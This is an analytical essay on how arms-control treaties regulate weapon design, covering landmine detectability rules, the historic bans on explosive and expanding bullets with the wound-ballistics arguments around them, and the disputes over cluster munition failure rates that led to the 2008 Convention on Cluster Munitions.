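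Six states chose to defer one or both sets of requirements, according to the declarations in the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*. Hungary expressly declined to defer. The table lists these declarations alongside the states' remarks from a month before the deadline, as recorded in the United Nations' *Summary record of the 1st meeting* (2010).

| State | Deferred detectability | Deferred self-destruction and self-deactivation | Position in November 2007 |
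|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes | Yes | Was modifying stored mines and would meet the deadline |
| Pakistan | Yes | Yes | Manufactured only detectable anti-personnel mines |
| Russia | Yes | Yes | Had destroyed about 9 million mines; did not say whether the rest complied |
| Latvia | Yes | No | Had ended its deferral in July |
| Belarus | No | For hand-laid mines | No longer used mines that did not comply |
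| Ukraine | No | Yes | Did not mention the deferral |

These answers came partly in response to pressure. Human Rights Watch (2007) told the meeting that only Pakistan had been clear about its position. But Pakistan's remark about manufacturing left unclear what it had done with its older mines, the only ones for which it could delay meeting the detectability requirement. After the ICRC and Human Rights Watch asked about the deadline, a Chinese delegate spoke again to assure the meeting that China's mines would comply in time. The ICRC then proposed that if the members could not establish how much progress each state had made, they should record that fact and make the matter a priority at later meetings.

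A year later Mark Hiznay, a researcher at Human Rights Watch, told the members that the deadline had passed with little transparency and no inquiries from other parties (Hiznay 2008, *Statement on General Observations, 10th Annual Conference of States Parties*). He objected to governments claiming compliance without giving details, and to other governments accepting those claims.

China has since stated that it modified or destroyed the stored mines that did not comply with the protocol. Outsiders cannot confirm this from the available numbers. In 2007 China reported destroying more than 50 tons of obsolete mines. According to Landmine Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy*, China said in 2014 that it had destroyed several hundred thousand mines over two decades and had kept "a very limited number" that complied with the protocol. It also told the Monitor that year that it had five million anti-personnel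 mines. The Monitor had previously estimated the stock at 110 million, and the destruction China described could explain only a tiny part of the difference. The earlier estimate was therefore probably far too high, or China destroyed many more mines than it reported.

### Reports and consultations

The protocol gives nobody the right to enter an arsenal and test a mine. Article 14 requires each state to prevent and punish violations by people under its control, and to consult the others about problems interpreting or applying the protocol. Article 13 provides for an annual conference and national reports. Pakistan's delegate praised this system in 2007 for being "non-intrusive", and that helps explain why states with large stocks of mines were willing to join.

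The reports are due by March 31 each year. UNODA's *State submissions of Amended Protocol II national annual reports* explains that they have a section on steps taken to meet the technical requirements, and others on subjects such as training, clearance and legislation. But Article 13 asks for information on "any of" these matters, so a state can report on training and omit the technical requirements. If nothing has changed since an earlier report, the state may send a summary sheet instead.

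In 2007, 46 of the 88 parties reported. By November 2025 the number had risen to 68 of 107, according to the list in the United Nations' *Final document* (2025). Among the major holders of anti-personnel mines, China, India, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea and the United States submitted reports, but South Korea withheld its report from the other parties. At the conference that produced the *Final document*, members could not agree to adopt the agenda or confirm the rules of procedure. The United Nations' *Draft final document* (2025) included a plan for experts to consider how to increase reporting, but the final version omitted it.

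Reporting rates are weak evidence of compliance, because most of the states that report have given up anti-personnel mines. In 2008 Hiznay counted only ten parties to the protocol that had not joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and argued that the protocol's rules on anti-personnel mines were relevant only to those ten. The protocol has become more important now that Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the Mine Ban Treaty. They remain bound by the protocol, so any anti-personnel mines they now produce must meet the 8-gramme rule.

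A standard that makes a weapon lawful can also make it easier to justify buying more. Human Rights Watch raised this problem in 2007, when it complained that India, Pakistan and South Korea had begun producing new anti-personnel mines "in the name of the CCW", the protocol's parent convention. But these states had not accepted a ban, and without new detectable mines they might have kept using old plastic ones. India told the 2007 meeting that it had produced no undetectable mines since the start of 1997. Hiznay later asked it to confirm that it was making a detectable version of the M14.

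### Low-metal mines since the protocol

The best-known cases of low-metal mines since 1998 come mostly from states outside the protocol and from armed groups. Myanmar, which has never joined, manufactures several types of anti-personnel mine, including a small plastic one modelled on the M14, and its army has laid mines throughout the country's civil war. North Korea has not joined either. In August 2015, wooden box mines, similar in principle to the German ones of 1942, maimed two South Korean soldiers in the demilitarised zone. The UN Command, which oversees the armistice on the southern side, concluded that North Korean troops had recently laid them, but North Korea denied responsibility.

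Armed groups have built similar weapons from household materials. In Afghanistan, the Taliban packed home-made explosive into plastic containers and replaced metal contacts in some pressure plates with carbon rods from batteries. In Colombia, FARC guerrillas made mines that contained almost no metal, using acid-filled syringes as fuzes. The protocol applies to every side in a civil war on a member's territory, so it bound FARC after Colombia joined in 2000. But an armed group cannot join the protocol, submits no reports and has no seat at the annual conference. Afghanistan became a member only in 2017, after years of such attacks.

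These cases do not show that every member of the protocol has complied. Nobody systematically tests the mines that members lay, and it is rarely possible to tell when an old mine without a washer was laid.

Even full compliance would leave mines just as dangerous to anyone who steps on them, since an M14 with a steel washer added to make it detectable injures a foot as badly as one without. Landmines and unexploded munitions killed 1,945 people and injured 4,325 in 2024, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Landmine Casualties Hit 4-Year High as States Exit Ban Treaty* (2025). Those figures cover many kinds of munition and do not separate detectable mines from others.

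## Limits on how bullets are built

Two nineteenth-century declarations restrict how bullets are built. One forbids explosive or incendiary filling in small projectiles, and the other forbids bullets that expand in the body, such as those whose hard jacket leaves part of the core exposed. Like the ban on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, both declarations ban use but work much like design requirements, because an army can issue solid or fully jacketed bullets instead.

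### The 400-gram limit of 1868

In 1863 the Russian army developed a bullet that exploded against hard surfaces, mainly for blowing up ammunition wagons. According to *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles*, a modified version from 1867 also exploded on contact with soft material, including people. Tsar Alexander II called for international regulation in 1868, and a military commission met in St Petersburg. In the resulting *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*, the parties agreed not to use against one another any projectile under 400 grams that is "either explosive or charged with fulminating or inflammable substances".

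According to the preamble, the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and disabling as many men as possible is enough for that. Weapons that uselessly aggravate the suffering of disabled men, or make their death inevitable, go beyond that aim. An ordinary bullet already disables the soldier it hits, so an explosive charge mostly makes the wound worse. An artillery shell can disable several soldiers when it bursts, and the delegates did not want to give up artillery. They chose 400 grams as the dividing line between bullets and shells. *Old Laws, New Bullets* (Trobec, 2026) calls this line arbitrary. It was far above the weight of rifle bullets of the time, which was roughly 30 grams.

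Russia had argued for a narrower ban. According to Parks, a Pentagon lawyer who represented the United States in later talks on ammunition, the delegates could not distinguish bullets designed to explode in flesh from those designed for hard targets, so they banned both. The broader ban was easy to check with scales and a chemical test, but it also covered projectiles with a real military use.

That use grew once armies had to shoot at aircraft and light armoured vehicles. A 20 mm cannon shell weighs only about 100 grams, and an explosive charge helps it destroy an engine or fuel tank. In 1923 a conference in The Hague declared that explosive and incendiary projectiles could be used by or against aircraft. Small explosive shells and grenades have since become standard equipment, mostly without protest.

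Lawyers now read the rule much more narrowly. *Exploding Bullets (Rule 78)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012), part of the ICRC's study of customary law, describes a prohibition on the anti-personnel use of bullets that explode within the human body. According to Just Security, the US position is narrower still and covers bullets "specifically designed" to do so. A rule about a bullet's weight and contents has thus become one about its effects or purpose, which the delegates of 1868 could not tell apart.

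### The 1899 ban on expanding bullets

The *Declaration (IV,3) concerning Expanding Bullets* forbids bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body", "such as" those with a hard envelope that "does not entirely cover the core" or "is pierced with incisions". Much of the later argument is about whether "such as" introduces only examples of construction or features that define the ban. On the first reading, a bullet with an opening in its tip is lawful as long as it does not expand easily, while on the second, the opening is enough to make it unlawful.

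Until the late nineteenth century, such a rule would have outlawed most rifle ammunition, because soft lead bullets flatten when they hit someone. Sweden proposed extending the 1868 declaration to these bullets at a conference in Brussels in 1874, but, as Trobec recounts, other states considered replacing them prohibitively expensive. The major European armies had nevertheless adopted jacketed bullets by 1899, because smokeless powder drove bullets so fast that they needed a hard metal jacket to withstand the forces in the barrel.

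Britain was the exception. Its soldiers complained that the jacketed .303 bullet passed through attackers without stopping them, so in the 1890s the arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, produced a version with an exposed lead tip. Hollow-pointed models followed. *Against the laws of humanity* (Chas, 2026) shows that humanitarian and national motives were closely mixed in the campaign against these bullets. The wounds shocked the public, but the other governments also had little to lose from a ban, as few armies besides Britain's used such bullets. British officials defended them as necessary against "savage" opponents, a use the declaration did not forbid because it applied only to wars between its parties.

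The scientific evidence against the dum-dum was weak. Paul von Bruns, a German surgeon, had fired expanding bullets into animal carcasses and reported terrible damage. British critics pointed out that he had used soft-nosed Mauser bullets, which differed from the British ones. William Crozier, the American delegate, argued that the conference was condemning the dum-dum without proof. He proposed banning any bullet that inflicted crueller wounds than necessary to put a man out of action at once. His wording would have stopped manufacturers from causing the same injury with a different bullet design, but someone would have had to decide how much injury was necessary. Only Britain and the United States voted against the final text. Britain joined in 1907, but the United States never has.

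### What bullets do in the body

A bullet crushes the tissue in its path, leaving a *permanent cavity*. It also pushes the surrounding tissue outwards for a few thousandths of a second, opening a much wider *temporary cavity*. Muscle and skin stretch and mostly spring back, but less elastic organs such as the liver may tear.

The size of both cavities depends largely on how quickly the bullet gives up its energy. For a bullet of mass *m* and cross-section *A*, moving through tissue of density *ρ*, the energy *E* falls with distance *x* approximately as follows:

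d*E*/d*x* = −(*ρCA*/*m*) × *E*

Here *C* is a number that depends on the bullet's shape. By this equation, the bullet loses the same fraction of its remaining energy in every centimetre it travels, and that fraction rises with the bullet's cross-section.

In a *soft-point* bullet, the jacket leaves the lead exposed at the nose. The lead flattens on impact and spreads backwards into a mushroom shape. A *hollow-point* has a cavity in the nose, and tissue forced into it pushes the walls outwards. Either design may double the bullet's diameter within a few centimetres, which quadruples its cross-section. If a bullet travelling point first would keep 85% of its energy over 10 cm, one with four times the cross-section would keep only 0.85⁴, or about 52%. It would therefore lose 48% of its energy instead of 15%.

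A *full metal jacket* bullet, whose jacket covers the nose, usually keeps its shape at first. But a pointed bullet's centre of gravity is behind its midpoint, so it is stable only while it spins fast enough. The spin that steadies it in air is far too slow in tissue, which is hundreds of times denser. After some distance the bullet *yaws* (turns sideways) and usually ends up travelling base first. A typical 7.62 mm rifle bullet's cross-section is roughly three and a half times as large from the side as from the front. In the example above, the bullet would lose about 43% of its energy over 10 cm travelled sideways, nearly as much as the mushroomed bullet.

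At high speed the sideways force can also bend the bullet, split its jacket and scatter fragments through the wound. Whether this happens depends on details the declaration does not cover. Parks (2010), in *International Legal Initiatives to Restrict Military Small Arms Ammunition*, describes tests in which Martin Fackler, a US Army surgeon, fired American and German versions of the standard NATO 7.62 mm bullet into gelatine. Both versions had complete jackets, but the German bullet, whose jacket was thinner, deformed and broke up, while the American one stayed intact.

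A jacketed bullet may therefore cause only a small wound if it leaves the body before it turns, as it often does in an arm or leg. An expanding bullet does its damage soon after it enters almost any part of the body, so the 1899 rule probably prevents some severe injuries. It doesn't prevent those that a jacketed bullet causes by turning or breaking up.

Armies adopted pointed bullets within about ten years of the declaration. In 1905, Germany replaced a 226-grain (14.6-gramme) round-nosed bullet with a 154-grain (10-gramme) pointed one. The new bullet left the barrel nearly 40% faster and with about 29% more energy, and its maximum range rose from 2,700 to 3,800 yards. Governments accepted more severe wounds at close range as a side effect. A designer could also pursue that effect deliberately within the rule, much as an AI developer might design around a limit on one measured ability. The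 Soviet 5.45 mm bullet of the 1970s, for example, has a complete jacket with an empty space under the tip, which moves the centre of gravity backwards and makes the bullet turn early in tissue.

### The proposed limit on energy

Coupland and Loye (2003), in *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning expanding bullets*, concluded that following the declaration's strict wording does not always prevent very large wounds, which appears to be its purpose. A surgical paper, *Wound ballistics, surgery and the law of war* (2000), proposed that legal debate should start from the energy a bullet deposits along its track rather than from how the bullet is built. A limit on that energy would be a performance threshold that applies equally whether a bullet expands, yaws or fragments.

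Governments had already rejected a related proposal. At the 1978–80 conference that produced the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, Sweden proposed new limits on small-calibre ammunition, chiefly because of the wounds the American M16 rifle had caused in Vietnam. Switzerland tried again in August 1994 with a draft protocol on small-calibre weapons. Prokosch's *The Swiss draft Protocol on Small-Calibre Weapon Systems* (1995) presented the draft as a way to update the dum-dum ban. Switzerland hosted annual meetings of experts from 1998 and submitted another proposal, *Protocol on Wound Ballistics Regulations for Small Calibre Weapons and Ammunition* (2000), before the Convention's 2001 review conference, which did not adopt it.

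Parks, who negotiated for the United States in 1978–80, opposes such limits partly because almost any military rifle bullet can yaw or deform at close range, so a strict limit on wounding effects could outlaw nearly all of them. The speed and pointed shape that worsen wounds at 50 metres also give a bullet its range and accuracy at 500 metres, and he argues that a legal test should weigh both effects. He also notes that in Fackler's tests Sweden's own 7.62 mm bullet did more damage than the American bullet Sweden had criticised.

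Some of Parks's other arguments are about motives. He claims that Sweden wanted to delay NATO's choice of a new rifle calibre while developing its own rifle, and that Switzerland wanted to keep a costly new firing range at Thun open. Even if he is right, these motives don't affect whether an energy limit would reduce suffering.

The limit would also have been hard to write. The energy a bullet deposits depends on the distance of the shot, the angle of impact and the material used to imitate flesh. Even bullets from the same box turn at different depths. Inspectors would have to fire many rounds and decide how many may exceed the limit, as they must when they check a failure rate. But cost was probably the larger obstacle. Most governments could accept the 1899 rule without changing their ammunition, while an energy limit strict enough to reduce wounds would have required many of them to replace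 theirs. Under the Convention's consensus rule, one objection was enough to block the limit.

### Open tips, hollow-points and the police

Snipers often use bullets with a small hole in the tip, where the jacket closes. Manufacturers form the jacket from the base upwards, which makes the base more uniform and the bullet more accurate. The ICRC's *Expanding Bullets* reports that the US Army's lawyers reviewed a bullet of this kind in 1990 and found it lawful because it did not expand or flatten easily and because its accuracy at long range justified its use by snipers. This reading gives a bullet's effect priority over the examples of construction. It was not unusual, since most military manuals also refer to easy expansion rather than to a particular type of nose.

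Later American reviews went further and defended bullets that do expand. The Pentagon's 2015 *Law of War Manual* allows expanding bullets unless they are "calculated to cause superfluous injury". According to Just Security's *The DOD Law of War Manual Returns Hollow Point Bullets*, the manual gives three reasons: the United States is not a party to the 1899 declaration, a 2013 review found that the ban is not customary law, and modern expanding bullets are not inherently inhumane. The ICRC considers the ban customary law binding on all states, and found no state except possibly the United States that claimed a right to use such bullets. British, Canadian and Australian manuals forbid them.

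Supporters of hollow-points mainly argue that they are safer for bystanders. In *Hollow Point Bullets*, Berry, a US Army lawyer, describes an invented but realistic scene in which an American soldier in Mosul fires repeatedly at a suicide bomber in a crowded market, and some of the bullets hit civilians. Berry argues that a bullet that stops in its target would reduce this danger. Christopher Greenwood, a British international lawyer, argued similarly at a Swiss-hosted meeting in 2001 that an injury inflicted to protect civilians isn't "unnecessary" suffering. The argument is strongest for hostage rescues and similar operations. It is much weaker for issuing expanding rifle bullets to a whole army, since in open country there may be nobody behind the target to protect.

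Police forces in many countries use hollow-points for these reasons. The ICRC accepts this outside armed conflict and adds that police usually fire hollow-points from pistols, which deliver much less energy than rifles. A typical 9 mm pistol bullet carries about 500 joules at the muzzle, compared with more than 3,000 for a 7.62 mm rifle bullet. A lawful jacketed rifle bullet that turns sideways can therefore do more damage than a police hollow-point, which the declaration bans in war.

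### The explosive .50-calibre round

In the 1980s the US Navy approved a .50-calibre (12.7 mm) bullet developed by the Norwegian company Raufoss for use against helicopters, light armour and other equipment. It contains an explosive, an incendiary mixture and a tungsten core. The bullet weighs 43 grammes, about a ninth of the 1868 limit, so the declaration, read literally, forbids it. Its defenders rely on the narrower modern rule and argue that the incendiary mixture has to burn before the explosive ignites, a delay that makes the bullet very unlikely to explode inside a person.

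The ICRC fired the bullet into blocks of glycerine soap and told US officials in December 1998 that it could explode in the body. Parks, who led the American response, objected to the method. Soap does not spring back as muscle does, so it preserves the temporary cavity at its widest, and an observer may mistake that cavity for the effect of an explosion. The blocks were 50 cm long, while an average man is about 30 cm thick. The ICRC had also fired the bullet at full speed from 100 metres, although the manufacturer had designed it mainly for targets 500 to 1,500 metres away.

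Experts from Norway, Belgium, Switzerland and the United States, the four countries that made the ammunition, attended a second test at Thun in September 1999. Parks reports that no bullet exploded in the soap or gelatine, but acknowledges that the official Swiss report noted possible late ignition in six of 18 shots and possible early ignition in two shots at full speed. These eight possible cases are close to the 50% that the ICRC later claimed for the two tests together. In 2004 Norway's defence research institute attributed the marks in the soap to gas from the incendiary in the nose rather than the main explosive. At the 2001 review conference no government disputed Norway's statement that the ammunition was lawful.

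The ICRC's test was whether the bullet could explode in a person under any circumstances, while the manufacturing states' test was whether its makers had designed it to. If a few rounds exploded at close range, the bullet would fail the first test but not the second. Parks also writes that US law and doctrine do not forbid soldiers to aim the round at people, which makes its intended purpose a weak safeguard for anyone it hits.

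### Checking bullets and proving violations

The construction features in the 1899 declaration are easy to check. A technician can saw a bullet in half lengthwise, see whether the jacket covers the nose and measure its thickness. Factories produce ammunition in large, nearly identical batches, and the marks on a cartridge case often identify the maker and year. Published standards are less helpful than they could be because NATO lets each member choose the jacket's material and thickness, and Parks found slight differences when he compared sectioned 5.56 mm bullets from several countries. A technician still has to fire open-tip bullets into gelatine to determine whether they expand "easily".

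A violation in the field is harder to prove. A soldier can file the tip off a jacketed bullet, so a bullet that complied when issued may not comply when fired. Severe wounds and scattered metal on an X-ray prove little, since lawful bullets can cause both. Finding hollow-points in an armoury does not prove a violation either, because the declaration forbids only their use and the police may need them. Investigators need the bullet, or enough of it to reconstruct its jacket, and evidence of who fired it.

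Coupland and Loye wrote in 2003 that they knew of alleged violations of the declaration but no proven ones. This is a good record, though partly because violations are hard to prove. Armies also had practical reasons to comply, since jacketed bullets feed more reliably, especially in machine guns. Britain is better evidence of restraint because it had wanted expanding bullets. It returned to jacketed bullets during the Boer War of 1899–1902, before it had accepted the declaration. By the time it joined, it had abandoned all plans to use expanding bullets in combat. Public anger and fear of retaliation may have mattered as much as the legal text.

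The Rome Statute of 1998, which established the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to use expanding bullets in wars between states. It repeats the wording of the 1899 Hague Declaration. An amendment adopted in 2010 extended the crime to civil wars. The prosecutor must also show that the accused knew the bullets would uselessly aggravate suffering or the wounding effect. Guidance from the Case Matrix Network suggests looking for bullets "not completely surrounded by hard casing" as physical evidence. Through 2025, the court had not convicted anyone of this crime.

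## Cluster munitions: a maximum failure rate or a ban

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosive devices, called submunitions or bomblets. One artillery shell can cover up to three hectares, which makes the weapon useful against dispersed troops and vehicles. But some bomblets always fail to explode, and these duds can kill people for years. In 2007 and 2008 governments argued over whether to allow only bomblets that had a self-destruct fuze or failed no more than 1% of the time, or to ban cluster munitions altogether.

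The 34-day war between Israel and Hezbollah in 2006 made the matter urgent. Israel fired roughly four million bomblets into southern Lebanon, and the UN-supported mine action centre there estimated that about a quarter had failed to explode. That November the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could not agree to negotiate a ban, so Norway invited willing states to Oslo. In February 2007 they committed to prohibiting cluster munitions that "cause unacceptable harm to civilians". This wording left open how many types would remain lawful. Britain proposed to ban only those whose bomblets lacked a fail-safe mechanism. Other states wanted to add a maximum failure rate, usually 1%.

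### The M85 in tests and in Lebanon

The argument centred on the M85, an Israeli bomblet that specialists regarded as the best of those with a self-destruct fuze. It weighs 292 grammes, and a 155 mm shell carries 49 of them. The shell opens 400 to 600 metres above the ground, and its spin throws most of the bomblets outwards. A ribbon on each bomblet unfurls and drags in the air, unscrewing a striker and freeing a small slide. The spin pushes the slide sideways until the detonator lies under the striker, which arms the bomblet. On impact, the striker should hit the detonator. As the slide moves, it also lights a slow-burning powder, which should fire the detonator 15 seconds later if the impact did not.

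The back-up starts only if the bomblet arms, and it uses the same detonator as the impact fuze. A fault in the arming sequence or the detonator therefore disables both.

Several manufacturers and governments said that tests of self-destructing bomblets showed failure rates below 1% or 2%. When British forces fired more than 100,000 M85s in Iraq in 2003, their commanders assumed a rate of 0.74%. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) checked such claims against the remains of bomblets found in Lebanon. King was a former British Army bomb-disposal officer, Dullum was the chief scientist of Norway's defence research institute, and Østern worked for Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearance charity that supported a ban.

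Israel had not released its firing records, so the researchers used the debris to work out how many shells had opened over each site. They confirmed 19 places where M85s had landed and studied six in detail, three of which gave firm results.

| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East of Aytarun | At most 4 | 196 | At least 19 | At least 9.6% |
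| South-east of Aytarun | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Bafliyah | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

Eight shells are a small sample, and it is biased towards high failure rates. The mine action centre knew only of places where someone had found duds, so a shell that left none could not enter the study. But this bias alone can't explain the figures. If each of a shell's 49 bomblets had an independent 1% chance of failing, 61% of shells would leave no duds (0.99⁴⁹ ≈ 0.61). The others would average about 1.3 duds each, an apparent failure rate of 2.6%. The eight shells averaged more than five duds each. The bias could be larger if failures were concentrated in a few bad batches. At another site, a clearance organisation estimated a failure rate of only 1.5 to 3% after a brief visit, although it expected a full search to find more duds.

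The researchers also left out shells that had opened too low or had hit the ground unopened. Three of these shells at Bafliyah left 43 duds from 147 bomblets, or 29%, and those duds also endanger whoever farms the land.

Many of the duds had visible damage. In some, the slot in which the slide moves was crimped, which can happen when one bomblet levers against the next as the stack leaves the spinning shell. In others, a fast spin had apparently bent the tab that holds a locking pin, the ribbon had torn off, or fragments from a bomblet exploding in mid-air had struck the fuze. About half of the duds from shells that opened normally were fully armed, which means both fuzes had failed. Some of these probably had faulty detonators.

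The M85 still performed much better than the American M42, M46 and M77, which have no self-destruct device and made up most of the bomblets fired into Lebanon. King and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from the device, because the types also differed in design, age, storage and manufacturing quality. A state that replaced its old bomblets with M85s would probably have left far fewer duds. But even a 1% failure rate across all the bomblets used in Lebanon would have left about 40,000 duds.

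### Why hard ground hid the problem

In 2004 Norway adopted a 1% limit on the failure rate of its own forces' cluster munitions, in any climate and on any terrain. After news outlets reported that its M85 bomblets had failed 2.04% of the time in tests, the defence minister ordered a larger trial. In September 2006 the army fired 192 shells containing 9,408 bomblets at a firing range in the mountains, where acoustic and optical sensors recorded each explosion. It found 104 duds, a failure rate of 1.11%.

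The range was a flat field of hard gravel, on which impact fuzes work well. The self-destruct device could have worked in only 35 bomblets, those that had armed but did not explode on landing. It destroyed 26 of them and failed in nine, a success rate of 74%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 85%. The remaining 95 duds had not fully armed, so the device could not have destroyed them.

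Let *u* be the share of bomblets that never arm, *i* the share of armed bomblets that fail on impact, and *s* the share of those that the device then destroys. The failure rate is:

*u* + (1 − *u*) × *i* × (1 − *s*)

In the Norwegian trial, *u* was 1.01%, *i* was 0.38% and *s* was 74%. Without any self-destruct device, the failure rate would have been 1.38%, and with a perfect one it would still have been 1.01%, just over the limit. The trial was therefore a poor test of the self-destruct device, on which the whole proposal rested. *i* rises on mud, snow or thick vegetation, and if it reached 20%, the same bomblets would fail about 6% of the time.

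The armed duds in Lebanon imply a similar figure. They were about 5% of all the bomblets, so if the device worked as often as in Norway, about one armed bomblet in five must have failed on impact. Soft ground probably doesn't explain this, since the sites were mostly hard and stony. The powder delays may have deteriorated, since the Israeli bomblets dated from 1990 and the Norwegian ones were only eight or nine years old, but King and colleagues doubted that age made much difference.

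The failure rate in the trial also depended on how the bomblets were tested. With the weaker of two propellant charges, 0.92% failed, compared with 1.47% with the stronger one, which spins the shell faster. Norway's stock therefore met the country's own limit with one charge but not the other, so a treaty would have to specify which result counted or how to average them. It would also need a rule to account for chance in the results. Once any bomblets fail, the 3/*n* rule no longer applies and a larger sample is needed. By the study's calculation, a test of 10,000 bomblets supports a claim of a failure rate below 1%, at 95% confidence, only if no more than 83 fail.

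### The "hazardous dud rate"

Some manufacturers and governments counted only duds that were fully armed. In an example from King and colleagues, a test of 5,000 bomblets leaves 350 duds, 35 of them armed. The failure rate is 7%, but the "hazardous dud rate" is 0.7%, so the weapon would meet a 1% limit only if unarmed duds were excluded. Germany used the more lenient definition in its draft protocol of May 2007, which would have outlawed cluster munitions with a "dangerous dud rate" of 1% or more. Amended Protocol II similarly counts only activated mines.

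The M85's manufacturer claimed a hazardous dud rate of 0.06% in a letter to an Australian Senate inquiry. The manufacturer compared this with rates of 20 to 40% for American bomblets, but those figures evidently covered all duds, hazardous or not. Based on the armed duds in Lebanon, the M85's hazardous dud rate was about 5%.

Supporters of the distinction between armed and unarmed duds assumed that unarmed ones would not explode. Norway's defence research institute expected to confirm this when it put 133 unarmed duds of two types into cement mixers, one at a time, for up to 30 minutes, to imitate rough handling and transport. But 32 of them exploded, including 18 of the 93 M85s. Drops from 12 metres onto a steel floor set off far fewer. The experiment did not include armed duds, so it does not show that the two are equally dangerous, and armed ones may well be worse. But a treaty that covered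 only armed duds would leave out devices that can explode during transport.

### Five features instead of a percentage

The final negotiations took place in Dublin in May 2008. Britain gave up its claim to an exception for the M85 two days before the end, and on May 30, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions. It is a possession ban, like the Mine Ban Treaty. It covers weapons that release explosive submunitions of less than 20 kg each, and it gives members eight years to destroy their stocks. Article 2(2)(c) excludes a weapon from the ban only if it has all of these characteristics:

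- fewer than ten explosive submunitions
- a weight of more than 4 kg for each submunition
- a design that lets each submunition detect and engage a single target object
- an electronic self-destruction mechanism in each submunition
- an electronic self-deactivating feature in each submunition

The M85 meets none of the five requirements. It has a self-destruct fuze, but the fuze burns powder and isn't electronic. The German SMArt 155 and the Franco-Swedish BONUS meet all five. Each is an artillery shell that releases two heavy submunitions with sensors that search for an armoured vehicle. The American Sensor Fuzed Weapon also seeks individual vehicles, but members may not have it because it releases 40 warheads that each weigh less than 4 kg.

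Inspectors can check most of these features on a single example. They can count the submunitions, weigh one and open it to look for the circuits, without firing thousands of rounds or disputing test conditions such as the ground surface. A maximum failure rate would have been especially hard to verify for advanced weapons. Showing a rate below 1% requires testing 299 submunitions without a failure, or about 150 SMArt shells, and King and colleagues considered statistically meaningful tests of such weapons prohibitively expensive.

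A cap on the number of submunitions also limits the harm if the claims about reliability are wrong. If 10% of submunitions fail, a shell with two of them leaves one dud every five firings on average, while a shell with 49 M85s leaves about five duds per firing. The requirement to engage a single target addresses another objection to cluster munitions, that they hit everything within a wide area at the moment of attack even if every bomblet works.

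The criteria also have weaknesses. They set no minimum reliability for the electronic mechanisms, so an unreliable submunition could comply. It is also harder to inspect a submunition's ability to distinguish a target than its weight. And the exception suited Germany, France and Sweden, whose companies already made shells that fitted it. Still, the exception lets an army lawfully attack tanks with submunitions, while no version of the weapon that scatters hundreds of bomblets over a field is lawful.

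### The failed protocol of 2011

The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan stayed outside the new treaty. They continued to negotiate within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where the talks produced technical standards instead of a general ban. The last draft, the convention's *Draft Protocol on Cluster Munitions* (2011), would have outlawed cluster munitions made before 1980. Parties could have kept later ones that met the standards in a technical annex, which allowed submunitions with a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, apparently including the M85.

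The draft would have let states postpone compliance for eight years and then for four more. In the meantime, they could have used non-compliant weapons to defend their territory or meet existing alliance obligations, if a senior commander or political authority approved. They would only have had to "endeavour" to fit a back-up self-deactivating feature, and only to submunitions developed in future. The draft relied on annual reports and had no provision for inspections.

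Supporters argued that modest rules for the states with the largest stocks would do more good than a ban those states would never join. About 50 governments, including Norway, Austria and Mexico, objected that the protocol would make lawful again the weapons most of them had just banned. Their objections blocked consensus, and the review conference ended in November 2011 without a protocol. This prevented a weaker alternative to the ban, but it also left the largest holders free to keep even their pre-1980 weapons.

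### American policy and the shells sent to Ukraine

In June 2008 US Defence Secretary Robert Gates ordered that, after 2018, US forces would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their submunitions unexploded "after arming". Like the hazardous dud rate, this measure excludes bomblets that never arm. The M85 would have met the limit in Norway, with a rate of about 0.1%, but not in Lebanon. Gates's policy was stricter in another respect, because it required weapons to meet the limit across the whole range of environments in which they were meant to operate.

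The limit never took full effect. In November 2017, about a year before the deadline, Deputy Defence Secretary Patrick Shanahan replaced the policy because the Pentagon did not have enough replacement weapons and considered cluster munitions necessary against large enemy formations. Commanders may now approve the older weapons until there are enough replacements, with no deadline. New purchases must meet the 1% limit or have advanced features that reduce the danger from duds.

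Congress had separately barred the transfer of cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1%, again counted after arming. President Biden waived this restriction in July 2023 to supply Ukraine, and by October 2024 the United States had announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions states should uphold ban treaty* (2025). The Pentagon said that the shells had a failure rate of no more than 2.35%, but did not publish the test data. In *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine*, Norwegian People's Aid called this figure wrong and estimated a rate of at least 20%. The shells reportedly included the M864, which carries old M42 and M46 bomblets without a self-destruct device. The charity was still clearing both types in Iraq and Lebanon.

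An M864 holds 72 bomblets, so the American figure implies fewer than two duds per shell and the charity's figure implies about 14. Neither figure comes from a count in Ukraine. The American one has the same defect as the earlier test results for the M85, while the charity's is based on older wars and on places that clearance teams had reason to search. The true rate seems likely to be well above 2.35%, because the more advanced M85 failed about 10% of the time in Lebanon.

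### Lithuania's withdrawal and the position in 2026

On March 6, 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. It cited national security as tensions in the region rose, according to Mines Action Canada. Lithuania also revived the technical argument of 2007, claiming in its notification of withdrawal that "enhanced safety mechanisms and self-destruct mechanisms" now minimised humanitarian concerns. At least 47 countries condemned the decision.

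In September 2025, Raymond Johansen, the secretary general of Norwegian People's Aid, disputed the technical claim in a foreword to the reissue of the organization's 2007 study, *M85*. He acknowledged that Russia and others had developed new self-destruct mechanisms since 2008, but wrote that no cluster munition on the market or in development changed the study's main conclusions. He also answered the common reply that all weapons leave duds. At a 10% failure rate, 500 ATACMS missiles with single warheads would leave 50 duds, while 500 carrying 950 bomblets each would leave 47,500. The alternatives he recommended included sensor-fuzed weapons, the kind the Convention exempts.

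This is strong evidence against the claim that better fuzes have solved the problem. It matters less to Lithuania's security argument, because a government that fears invasion may accept duds on its own land. Johansen replies that modern alternatives work as well or better, a military judgement that the M85 study did not test.

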